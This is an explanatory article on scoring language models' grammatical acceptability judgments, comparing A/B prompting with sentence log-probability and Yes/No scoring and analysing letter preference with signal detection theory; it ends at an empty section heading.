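# Asking a language model to answer A or B: letter preference, the two-sentence format and how scoring methods compare

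## How a model answers A or B, and how the same question can be scored without letters

An A/B prompt gives a language model two options, labelled A and B, and the letter the model returns counts as its answer. Researchers use the format to test what models know, to have one model judge which of two texts is better, and to ask models for opinions. It is inexpensive and easy to mark, but the result doesn't depend only on the options, because many models lean towards one letter whatever it stands for.

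Grammar is convenient for studying this because a researcher can put the same question to a model without using letters. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods for finding which of two sentences a model treats as acceptable. The methods that showed the model both sentences at once mostly did worse than those that took one sentence at a time.

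### From tokens to sentence scores

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. From the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, describe the probability of a token given its context as the basic unit of what such models do. To produce text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

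The same numbers give a probability for a sentence that somebody else wrote. Feed the sentence in, note the probability the model gave to each token just before reaching it, and multiply. Since products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, researchers take logarithms and add. The result is the sentence log probability, or LP:

$$\mathrm{LP}(s) = \log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \log P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

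Here $t_i$ is the i-th token of the sentence $s$, $t_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it, and $|s|$ is the number of tokens. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.05 and a log probability of about −0.7 − 2.3 = −3.0. A score closer to zero means the text is more probable.

A base model has learned only to predict text in this way. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on preferences between responses, so that it answers a request where a base model might simply continue it. Both kinds still produce next-token probabilities, but they need different prompt formats. Ide and colleagues gave their base models plain text that ended in "Answer:" and put the same messages into chat format for the tuned models.

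A sentence can be probable without being grammatical. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) treat a sentence's probability as depending on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the wording contains an error. A common message with a mistake in it can therefore be more probable than a rare message without one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Some linguists see this as evidence against using probability to test a model's knowledge of grammar. They argue that a person can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that knows grammar should have a probability cut-off that separates good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that no clean cut-off should exist if the message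 also affects probability, and that comparing two sentences becomes informative when they carry nearly the same message.

That is the job of a minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one targeted way, one acceptable and one not.

- These casseroles disgust Kayla.
- \*These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

Linguists use an asterisk to mark an unacceptable sentence. This pair comes from BLiMP, a benchmark that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated from templates written by linguists. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set isolates one contrast, such as subject-verb agreement. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, because extra length and rare words lower a sentence's probability even if it is grammatical. When 20 people judged a sample of the pairs, their majority vote matched the benchmark's labels 96.4% of the time and individual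 judgments matched 88.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The casseroles pair in five methods

The table shows how five of the nine methods present that pair to the model. The wording follows the English examples of Ide and colleagues, who wrote five versions of each template and averaged over them.

| Method | What the model receives | What decides | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | "These casseroles disgust Kayla."; separately, the version with "disgusts" | Higher LP | One-sentence |
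| In-template LP | "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." and then one of the sentences; separately, the same with the other | Higher LP of the whole text | One-sentence |
| Yes/No scoring | "Is the following sentence grammatically acceptable?", a request for Yes or No, and one of the sentences; separately, the same with the other | Higher probability of "Yes" against "No" | One-sentence |
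| In-template comparative LP | "The following sentence A is grammatically acceptable while B is not." and then both sentences; separately, the same with the sentences swapped | Higher LP of the whole text | Two-sentence |
| A/B prompting | A question about which sentence is acceptable, a request for A or B, and both sentences under their letters | The letter | Two-sentence |

The last column matters most for what follows. In a one-sentence format, the model receives each sentence in a separate input, and the researcher then compares the two scores. In a two-sentence format, the model receives both sentences in the same input.

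Plain LP uses no instruction. Its known weakness is sensitivity to length. The benchmark controls length in vocabulary items but not in tokens, so if a model's tokenizer splits one verb into more pieces than the other, the sentence with that verb has more terms in its sum and tends to score lower. MeanLP tries to correct for this by dividing the score by the number of tokens, $|s|$, and PenLP by dividing it by $((5+|s|)/6)^{0.8}$, which is a gentler correction. All three scores can also be computed on sentences inside a template, which makes six of the nine methods.

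In-template LP puts a statement before each sentence saying that the sentence is acceptable, to steer the model towards grammar. The statement is identical for both sentences and comes before them, so it adds the same amount to each total. The comparison therefore depends only on how probable each sentence is as a continuation of that statement.

The comparative version scores a text stating that A is acceptable and B is not, first with the casseroles sentences in one order and then in the other. Both texts contain the same two sentences, so length needs no correction. The letters are choice identifiers (symbols that stand for options), and the model has to connect each letter with its sentence for the claim to help, but it doesn't have to produce a letter. Of the nine methods, only A/B prompting requires that.

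Yes/No scoring asks about each sentence alone and computes a normalised probability:

$$P(\text{"Yes"} \mid s) = \frac{P_{\text{LLM}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid s)}{P_{\text{LLM}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid s) + P_{\text{LLM}}(\text{"No"} \mid s)}$$

$P_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the model gives to the word as the start of its reply. Dividing by the sum excludes any probability on other words. The model's choice is the sentence with the higher value, even if both values are above one half. Hu and Levy had scored their Yes/No questions more strictly. They counted the answer for a good sentence as correct only if "Yes" was more probable than "No", and the answer for a bad sentence only if "No" was more probable than "Yes".

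For A/B prompting, Ide and colleagues first used a system message, which sets the model's task before the user's message, to tell the model to compare the quality of sentences. In the user's message, they said that one sentence was acceptable and the other was not, asked which was acceptable, requested A or B as the answer, and listed the two sentences. They assigned the sentences to the letters at random. In their equivalent prompt, Hu and Levy labeled the sentences 1 and 2, and they averaged the results over both orders.

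### Three ways to read the letter

The most direct method compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token after the prompt and takes the letter with the higher one. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used it for the open models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. The method works well because a letter is usually one token, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) confirmed for the letters A to J in all its main models. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that some studies treat the space before the letter as a separate token and others as part of the letter's token. With commercial models, some token probabilities may be unavailable. *MORABLES* (2025) could get only the 20 most probable tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the answer labels were consistently among them.

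Comparing the probabilities of two letters ignores everything else the model might write. In an extreme case from *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for a forecast from five permitted numbers, in a prompt that also quoted a multiple-choice question. The model was about to answer the quoted question, so the five numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion, but the scoring program still returned a forecast from them. The problem is milder with ordinary questions. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) note that a model may open with "I believe the answer is A", or with "A possible answer could be C", where the first "A" is an article rather than a choice. They start the model's reply for it, with words such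 as "The correct option is:", and read the next token. This raised average accuracy for all eight models they tested, by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points.

A second approach forces the output to be one of the two letters. Ide and colleagues used software that blocks every other continuation, after many replies in early trials broke the rule. They also turned off random sampling, so the program always took the most probable permitted token. If each letter is a single token, this gives the same answer as comparing the two probabilities. Neither method shows whether the model would otherwise have written that letter or something quite different.

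A researcher can also let the model write freely and parse the text afterwards with rules, a trained classifier or a second model. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), the second model can label a reply as having no clear answer or several conflicting ones, which a forced letter can't show. The way an answer is read can change the result. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first letter with the written answer on opinion questions. The two disagreed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, partly because it often refused to answer, and 13% for the largest. Those models date from 2023, so the figures are more a warning about the method than a description of current systems.

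### Evidence plus lean

A simple model describes what happens when a preference for a letter meets a preference for a sentence. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of answering A divided by the probability of answering B. Zero means an even chance, and a positive value means that A is more likely. The model is one addition:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \text{evidence for the option under A} + \text{lean towards A}$$

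The evidence is how strongly the model's information favours the option under A over the option under B. Swapping the options reverses the sign of the evidence but doesn't change the model's lean towards one letter, because that lean comes from the answer format.

For example, the evidence in a pair might favour the better sentence by 0.5, while the model leans towards A by 0.8. When the better sentence is under A, the log-odds of A are 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the probability of A is 79% and the model answers correctly. When the better sentence is under B, the evidence counts against A, and the log-odds of A are −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. The probability of A is then 57%, so the model answers A again and is wrong. It scores one out of two, even though the evidence favoured the better sentence both times.

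So the lean determines the answer whenever it is larger than the evidence, and otherwise it doesn't change which option wins. If the evidence had favoured the worse sentence by 0.5, the model would still have answered A twice, and one of those answers would have been right, whereas both would have been wrong without the lean. A lean therefore moves accuracy on close questions towards 50%, and lowers it only to the extent that the model would otherwise have got more of them right than wrong. Ide and colleagues put the correct option under A half the time by random draw, which keeps a model from scoring higher because of its lean but does not correct the individual answers.

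Yes/No scoring avoids this particular problem. Suppose the log-odds of "Yes" are 0.6 for the good sentence and 0.1 for the bad one, and a bias toward "Yes" adds 0.8 to both. They become 1.4 and 0.9, so the good sentence still scores higher. Under Hu and Levy's stricter scoring, the bias can still cause errors, because a bad sentence has to get a "No". A/B prompting gives only one set of log-odds per question, with nothing to compare it to unless someone asks again with the sentences in the other order.

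Zheng and colleagues write the observed probability of a letter as proportional to a prior for the letter times the model's belief about the option's content. Taking logarithms turns that product into the sum above. Their prior, like the lean here, combines any effect of the letter itself with any effect of its position in the list. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure for models that judge pairs of responses, and traces it to work on paired comparisons that Davidson and Beaver published in 1977.

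It also fits data reasonably well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, modelled the verdicts of such judges on four datasets, with a separate constant for each judge's preference between the first and second slot. Including that constant cut the prediction error (log loss) on verdicts not used in the fitting by 14–23%. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, reordered the options of multiple-choice questions for 41 open models. Answers changed mostly where the two leading options had been close in probability. In the median case, a question whose answer changed had, 85% of the time, a smaller gap than one whose answer held. This is roughly what we would expect if the lean matters only when the evidence is weak, but the match is loose because the measured gap already includes the lean.

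The least certain assumption is that a model's lean toward one option is constant, because a lean estimated on one set of questions may not apply to another. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) used one shared position term for all the features on which a model compared items, and found that separate terms would hardly have changed the estimated scores, but the position effect there was small to begin with. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replicated political-science studies and gave the model each pair in both orders. The same model favoured the second-listed statement in one study and showed almost no overall preference in another, although the share of answers that changed with the order was nearly the same (8.8% and 8.5%).

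## Nine methods compared on pairs of sentences

Ide and colleagues published the final version of their comparison in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They tested eight models, one base and one instruction-tuned from each of four families released between late 2023 and mid-2024: Llama-3 (70 billion parameters), Mixtral (8x7B), Qwen2 (57B) and Yi-1.5 (34B). They tested Llama-3 and Qwen2 on both English and Chinese sentences, Mixtral only on English and Yi-1.5 only on Chinese, which makes six models per language and twelve combinations of model and language.

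Newer models do better when they have to choose between two sentences. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, on pairs from linguistics articles. Most of the models scored above the human baseline of about 93%. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), forced choice beats sentence probability by a wide margin in the larger Gemma 4 models. The ranking of methods below therefore applies to one generation of models.

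### The pairs and the templates

The English test used all 67,000 pairs of BLiMP. The Chinese test used the 16,000 pairs of *CLiMP* by Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2021), which follows the same design and has 16 sets of 1,000 pairs. When 16 native speakers checked 240 pairs, the majority agreed with the benchmark's label 97.1% of the time.

Even so, some of the Chinese pairs in CLiMP are faulty. Song, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *SLING*, examined the first 50 pairs on the *ba* construction, which moves the object in front of the verb. Six had the wrong label, at least nine contained two acceptable sentences and four made no sense. One pair contrasts "Wu investigated the library" with "Wu was investigated by the library", but both are grammatical in Chinese. People who have to pick one will presumably pick the likelier event, which may be how such pairs passed the check. A method that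 favours probable sentences will tend to pick it too, and be marked correct even though the choice doesn't show knowledge of grammar. This could inflate the accuracy of the LP methods on CLiMP, but the published results don't separate faulty pairs from sound ones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Ide and colleagues put no worked examples in their templates, and in A/B prompting they showed the model each pair in just one random order per template. Hu and Levy had averaged over both orders. Laubrock (2026) also did so in *Represented but misread*, where six base models and their tuned versions judged whether a human or an AI had written a text, and found that the models' two-way answers often depended on the order of the options.

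### Accuracy by method

The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the nine methods. Guessing would score 50%. The last column is the share of A/B answers that were "A", and the right answer was A about half the time.

| Benchmark and model | LP | In-template LP | In-template comparative LP | A/B prompting | Yes/No scoring | Share of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BLiMP (English)** | | | | | | |
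| Llama-3 | 79.6 | 84.4 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 77.1 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 81.9 | 88.9 | 56.6 |
| Mixtral | 82.5 | 84.0 | 72.1 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 70.1 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 82.3 | 83.5 | 68.4 | 80.5 | 84.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 62.7 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 79.7 | 80.1 | 58.5 | 82.5 | 86.8 | 45.7 |
| **CLiMP (Chinese)** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3 | 83.2 | 85.7 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 76.3 | 70.5 |
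| Llama-3-Instruct | 80.4 | 82.9 | 58.2 | 69.2 | 76.9 | 72.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 52.7 |
| Yi-1.5-Chat | 85.3 | 86.8 | 61.8 | 75.5 | 81.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 68.1 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 85.4 | 86.2 | 60.6 | 80.9 | 83.9 | 46.1 |

In-template LP, which scores a sentence placed after a statement that it is acceptable, beat plain LP in all twelve settings. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 6.4 points, and all were statistically significant. In-template LP was the best of the nine methods for all six models on CLiMP. On BLiMP, Yes/No scoring was best for five of the six models, though its lead for Mixtral was only 0.1 points.

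Ide and colleagues write that the methods showing two sentences "consistently underperformed" their one-sentence counterparts. They compare in-template comparative LP with in-template LP, and A/B prompting with Yes/No scoring. In-template comparative LP did consistently score lower than in-template LP, by 11.9 to 25.6 points across all twelve settings. A/B prompting scored lower than Yes/No scoring in eleven settings, and the average gap over all twelve was 5.5 points. The exception is base Llama-3 on BLiMP, where A/B prompting scored 77.4% and Yes/No scoring 73.6%. This looks more like a weak Yes/No result than a strong A/B one, since the tuned version of the same model reached 88.9% with Yes/No scoring. The 3.8-point gap is also about as large as the variation between templates, although A/B prompting stays ahead if each method gets its best template (79.5% against 77.8%).

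The case against A/B prompting is weaker on BLiMP when it is compared with plain LP, the usual method in earlier work. A/B prompting significantly beat plain LP for Llama-3-Instruct, Qwen2 and Qwen2-Instruct. For Qwen2-Instruct, it also beat in-template LP. On CLiMP, however, it lost to plain LP for all six models, by 4.5 to 15.2 points.

A/B results also depended more on the wording of the prompt than in-template LP results did. The standard deviation across the five templates was 3 points or more in nine of the twelve settings for A/B, but never more than 1 point for in-template LP. A preference for one letter that changes with the wording could produce that variation, but the share of "A" answers is available only as an average over templates, so this can't be checked.

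The best models' Yes/No results on BLiMP (88.9% and 89.0%) are slightly above the 88.6% that Warstadt and colleagues reported for individual people and clearly below the 96.4% they reported for the majority vote. Ide and colleagues mistakenly describe 88.6% as the majority vote of 20 crowd workers.

### Token length and voting

In-template LP did well despite a known handicap. For each pair, Ide and colleagues subtracted the unacceptable sentence's token count from the acceptable sentence's, and correlated this difference with whether the method chose correctly. A negative correlation means the method makes more errors when the acceptable sentence is longer.

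| Benchmark | Yes/No scoring | In-template LP | In-template PenLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (BLiMP) | −0.019 | −0.118 | 0.094 |
| Chinese (CLiMP) | 0.051 | −0.135 | 0.182 |

The values for in-template LP are negative because every extra token lowers the sum. PenLP overcorrects for length, so it makes more errors when the unacceptable sentence is longer. Yes/No scoring has almost no length bias because it compares the probabilities of one-word answers rather than of the sentences.

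The length-corrected scores, MeanLP and PenLP, were less accurate than plain LP in every setting. MeanLP was 2.3 to 2.9 points lower on BLiMP and 8.7 to 11.1 points lower on CLiMP, while PenLP's drops were smaller. A/B prompting shows no corresponding correlation and doesn't add up the probabilities of the sentences' tokens, so this kind of length bias is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy.

In-template LP and Yes/No scoring made partly different errors. On BLiMP, Yes/No scoring was better at subject-verb agreement and at binding, which concerns what words such as "him" and "himself" can refer to. In-template LP was better at ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies) and at quantifiers such as "fewer than six". Ide and colleagues found little or no relation between Yes/No scoring's advantage and whether the acceptable sentence was the longer one, so they leave the cause open.

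Both methods had trouble when the two sentences contained the same words in a different order:

- What reports did Rose hate and James find?
- \*What did Rose hate reports and James find?

Average accuracy was 71.6% on sets of this kind and 87.9% on the others. People show a smaller drop, from 89.7% to 83.1%.

Since the two methods make different errors, combining them by vote should help. Each method had five sets of answers, one per template. Ide and colleagues drew five of these ten sets at random, took the majority answer for each pair, and averaged the accuracy over ten such draws. A mixture of the two methods beat the best single template of either one by 0.3 to 2.9 points in eleven of the twelve settings. The exception was Mixtral-Instruct on BLiMP.

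Voting by itself contributed little. With Qwen2 on BLiMP, five Yes/No votes reached 89.5% and five in-template LP votes reached 84.3%. Combining three Yes/No votes with two in-template LP votes reached 90.2%, the highest English score in the study, so the weaker method added information that the stronger one lacked. On CLiMP, the best mixture always had three in-template LP votes, and with Qwen2 it reached 90.5%. The votes did not include A/B answers, so the experiment can't show whether those would add information that the other two methods lack.

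### Accuracy when the right answer is A, and when it is B

Ide and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of A/B prompting partly to a preference for one letter. Only the two Yi models chose A and B at rates within 7 percentage points of each other. A model's preference can also vary with language and tuning. Qwen2 answered A 54.0% of the time in English and 35.9% in Chinese. In English, the base Mixtral model answered A 70.1% of the time and the tuned one 45.9%.

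Simple algebra turns these shares into something more informative: how often the model was right when the right answer was A, and how often when it was B. The paper does not report these two figures. Call them $h_A$ and $h_B$, in percent. Each letter is right half the time, so overall accuracy is their average:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h_A + h_B}{2}$$

The model answers A whenever it is right on the first half of the questions and whenever it is wrong on the second half:

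$$\text{share of A} = \frac{h_A + (100 - h_B)}{2}$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$h_A = \text{accuracy} + (\text{share of A} - 50)$$

$$h_B = \text{accuracy} - (\text{share of A} - 50)$$

On BLiMP, Mixtral answers "A" 70.1% of the time, 20.1 points above an even split. Its accuracy of 76.5% is therefore the average of 96.6% on pairs where the good sentence is under A and 56.4% on pairs where it is under B. This calculation assumes only that the random draw put the good sentence under each letter equally often, which is very nearly true with thousands of pairs.

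The gap between the two figures also sets a minimum for how many answers depended on the order of the sentences. Swapping the sentences in every question would have changed Mixtral's choice of sentence in at least 40% of the pairs. For Llama-3-Instruct on CLiMP, the minimum is 46%. That model was correct only 46.4% of the time when the right answer was B, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

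Human observers show the same pattern. In experiments where a person must say which of two time intervals contained a signal, a preference for one interval raises the percentage correct for that interval and lowers it for the other, even though the person detects the signal equally well in both. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* gives this as a reason not to assume that forced choice is free of bias.

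### Accuracy without the lean

Psychologists separate an observer's ability to tell two cases apart from a tendency to give one answer. The framework is signal detection theory, and it makes it possible to estimate how accurate a model would have been with the same evidence and no lean. The estimates below are a new calculation from the averages of Ide and colleagues, who did not make it themselves. It needs three assumptions:

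- The evidence for the good sentence varies from pair to pair in a normal, bell-shaped distribution.
- The spread of that distribution is the same whether the good sentence is under A or B.
- The lean is constant across pairs, and removing it leaves the evidence unchanged.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula for sensitivity in the case of equal spread:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

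The function $z$ turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here a hit ($H$) is an answer of A when A is right, and a false alarm ($FA$) is an answer of A when B is right. Since $FA$ is $100\% - h_B$ and the distribution is symmetric, the formula becomes $d' = z(h_A) + z(h_B)$. A model with no lean would have its threshold halfway between the two cases, so its accuracy would be

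$$\Phi\left(\frac{z(h_A) + z(h_B)}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a distance back into a proportion. For Mixtral, $z(96.6\%)$ is 1.83 and $z(56.4\%)$ is 0.16. Half their sum is 0.99, which corresponds to an accuracy of 84.0%.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy when A is right | Accuracy when B is right | A/B accuracy as published | Estimate without the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BLiMP (English)** | | | | |
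| Llama-3 | 82.4 | 72.4 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 88.5 | 75.3 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| Mixtral | 96.6 | 56.4 | 76.5 | 84.0 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 76.4 | 84.6 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2 | 84.8 | 76.8 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 78.2 | 86.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| **CLiMP (Chinese)** | | | | |
| Llama-3 | 88.5 | 47.5 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 92.0 | 46.4 | 69.2 | 74.5 |
| Yi-1.5 | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.2 | 74.3 |
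| Yi-1.5-Chat | 72.2 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2 | 63.2 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 77.0 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 81.1 |

For Mixtral, letter preference explains almost all of the lost accuracy. With the preference removed, its estimated accuracy is about the same as with in-template LP (84.0%) and Yes/No scoring (84.1%). The preference explains much less of the loss elsewhere. Llama-3-Instruct on CLiMP has the strongest preference, but removing it raises accuracy only to 74.5%, compared with 76.9% for Yes/No scoring and 82.9% for in-template LP. Yi-1.5 has almost no letter preference and still trails in-template LP by 13 points.

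In eight of the twelve settings, the estimated gain is below one point, because a small preference for one letter changes the answer only on close questions. The average gain is 1.8 points, about a third of the average gap between A/B prompting and Yes/No scoring. Mixtral accounts for a third of that gain. On these assumptions, most of the gap comes from weaker evidence for the right sentence, perhaps because answering with a letter is harder.

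These estimates depend on the assumed shape of the evidence, especially for models with a strong lean. Mixtral's two accuracies alone would allow any result between 56.4% and 96.6%. If the model had no useful evidence on the pairs that its lean decided, removing the lean would replace a fixed answer with a guess, and accuracy would stay at 76.5%. The pairs with shuffled words make this a practical concern, because a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard pairs won't produce a single bell curve. The estimate of 84.0% could then be too high.

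The assumption of equal spread may also fail. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) fitted signal detection models to three language models answering trivia questions and found unequal spread in all 42 conditions. For the two tuned models, the ratio of the spreads was often around 0.6. If one of Mixtral's distributions were 0.6 times as wide as the other, the estimate would be 79% or 89%, depending on which was narrower. For Llama-3-Instruct on CLiMP, it would be 69% or 81%, still below in-template LP. But Cacioli compared correct answers with incorrect ones, which are different kinds of text. In A/B prompting, the two cases are the same kinds of pairs in opposite orders, so equal spread is a more natural assumption.

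The third assumption has some precedent. Laubrock assumes that the order of the answer options should shift a model's bias but not its sensitivity. However, a model might compare two sentences less accurately in one order than in the other, and then correcting for a constant bias would not be enough.

Averaging over templates creates an error in the other direction. If a model leans towards A with some wordings and towards B with others, its average share will be near 50%, and the calculation will miss most of the accuracy lost to the lean. This could have happened with Yi-1.5. If each of its templates leaned by 20 points, as strongly as Mixtral's average, but in directions that nearly cancelled out, its accuracy without the lean would be about 80%. That is slightly above its Yes/No score of 78.2% but well below the 87.4% of in-template LP. The gap to in-template LP is therefore the safer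 evidence that something besides the letter preference lowers A/B accuracy. Results for each template, with every pair in both orders, would show how much of the loss comes from the letter preference.

### A method with two sentences and no letter to choose

In-template comparative LP had the lowest accuracy of all nine methods in eleven of the twelve settings. In the twelfth, Llama-3 on CLiMP, it was 0.2 points above A/B prompting. Letter preference can't explain the low accuracy, because the model never has to choose a letter and the letters are in the same places in both texts.

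Ide and colleagues read the poor results of both methods as a sign that models struggle with choice identifiers. For the comparative method, this would have to mean trouble connecting a letter with its sentence. The way the score is built suggests another possible reason. Write $g$ for the good sentence and $b$ for the bad one. Leaving out the parts of the template that are the same in both texts, the scores are approximately

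$$\text{good sentence first: } \log P(g) + \log P(b \mid g)$$

$$\text{bad sentence first: } \log P(b) + \log P(g \mid b)$$

The difference between them, which decides the answer, is

$$[\log P(g) - \log P(b)] - [\log P(g \mid b) - \log P(b \mid g)]$$

The first bracket is close to what in-template LP measures. The second is the good sentence's advantage when it comes second, and it counts against the right answer. If the good sentence is ahead by 3 when it comes first and by 2 when it comes second, the comparative score favours it by only 1. The subtraction therefore removes much of the evidence from a model that assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences in either position. The remaining score mainly reflects the effect of the opening claim that A is acceptable and B is not. The published accuracies don't show the two brackets separately, so it is unclear how far they cancel out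 in practice.

Instruction tuning also had opposite effects on the two methods. In all six pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model scored 1.2 to 4.5 points higher with A/B prompting and 2.1 to 10.0 points lower with in-template comparative LP. This suggests that the two methods fail for different reasons, since otherwise tuning would be expected to help both or hurt both.

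## What a model must do to answer with a letter

To answer the casseroles question with a letter, a model has to read the question and both sentences, judge each sentence, compare the two judgments, match the chosen sentence to its letter, and make that letter the most probable next token. The task requires these steps, but a model may not perform them separately or in this order. They help explain why A/B prompting is less accurate than the scoring methods, which leave most of them to the researcher or drop them.

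| Step | LP | Yes/No scoring | Sign of failure in A/B answers, if each pair appears in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the question and the options | Model reads one sentence and no question | Model reads the question and one sentence | Answers have nothing to do with grammar, or aren't letters |
| Judge each sentence | Model | Model | Model picks the wrong sentence in both orders |
| Compare the judgments | Researcher | Researcher | Choice changes with the order, mostly on close pairs |
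| Connect the winner with its letter | Not needed | Not needed | Choice changes with the order even on easy pairs |
| Output the letter | Not needed | Model outputs "Yes" or "No" | Same letter in both orders, or a high probability for some other word |

Yes/No scoring doesn't need the fourth step because "Yes" means the same thing in every prompt. "A" stands for whichever sentence the researcher gave that label, so the model has to work out its meaning each time.

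In practice, different faults can produce the same answers. A model that can't connect sentences with letters may default to one letter, just as a model with a strong preference for that letter would. A model that picks the wrong sentence in both orders may have judged badly or misread the question as a request for the bad sentence. One way to separate the causes is to ask a question so easy that the model can't misjudge it. If the letter is still wrong, the fault lies in a later step.

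### Prompts compared with direct probabilities

Hu and Levy were the first to systematically compare a model's answers to questions about language with the probabilities it assigns. They tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations. In each of four experiments, they measured probabilities directly and tried three prompts.

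| Experiment | Task | Material | Direct measure | Prompted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict the last word | 384 factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the real last word | Probability of that word after a question about what comes next |
| 2 | Choose the likelier last word | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | The more probable word | The more probable word after a question that names both |
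| 3a | Judge one sentence | 735 pairs from BLiMP and a similar benchmark, SyntaxGym | The more probable sentence | "Yes" or "No" for each sentence |
| 3b | Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The more probable sentence | "1" or "2" |

The direct measure nearly always did at least as well as the prompts. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when the prompt gave it an instruction.

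Prompted accuracy rose from Experiment 3a to Experiment 3b for every model that scored above chance. A general bias towards "Yes" lowers accuracy under the strict scoring of 3a but not under the Yes/No scoring of Ide and colleagues, so the improvement in 3b may come from making a comparison at all rather than from having both sentences in one input.

Hu and Levy also checked whether the two kinds of measurement agreed pair by pair. For the direct measure, they subtracted the log probability of the bad sentence from that of the good one. For the prompt in 3b, they did the same with the log probabilities of the two answers, "1" and "2". They correlated the two sets of differences, which is more informative than comparing accuracies because two methods can both score 80% but be right about different pairs.

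Agreement generally weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word, and sentence comparison was the least like it. It also weakened as the prompts became less direct. In the simplest prompt for Experiment 1, the unfinished sentence comes last, so the model can continue it. In the most complex one, a further question separates the sentence from the answer. Hu and Levy ranked the tasks and prompts by intuition, so the trend depends on that ranking being right. But it is what we would expect if every extra step between the probabilities and the answer adds errors.

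Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt can't prove that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge. To answer correctly, a model must both have the information and report it in the requested form, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two was missing. Linguists similarly distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's sentence probabilities could count as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

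The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against such a distinction for language models. A person who stumbles over a long sentence can get it right with more time, but extra time doesn't help a model that computes its probabilities in a fixed way, so Katzir concluded that the model's errors must be errors of competence. Hu and Levy answer that worked examples in the prompt, or room to reason before answering, can correct a model's errors. This seems right to me for a single failed prompt, because if two examples are enough to fix an answer, the model probably didn't learn the grammar from them.

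Direct probabilities can also understate what a model can do. In a small Chinese version of Experiment 3b, GPT-3.5 scored about 60% with direct probabilities and about 80% with prompts. Hu and Levy tentatively suggest that a model built mainly for English handles a Chinese sentence poorly without context, and that the prompt supplied some. In-template LP also gives the sentence a context. Ide and colleagues criticise the earlier study for testing only basic prompts and basic probability measures.

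It's also uncertain whether prompts and probabilities draw on the same knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) looked for evidence that models consult their own sentence probabilities when they judge grammar, and found none. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* points out that this is a null result, but treats it as a real possibility that models use different knowledge to judge sentences than to generate them. In that case, a low A/B score might reflect weakness in the knowledge used for judging, and not just trouble with reporting.

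### Why the gap narrows in larger models

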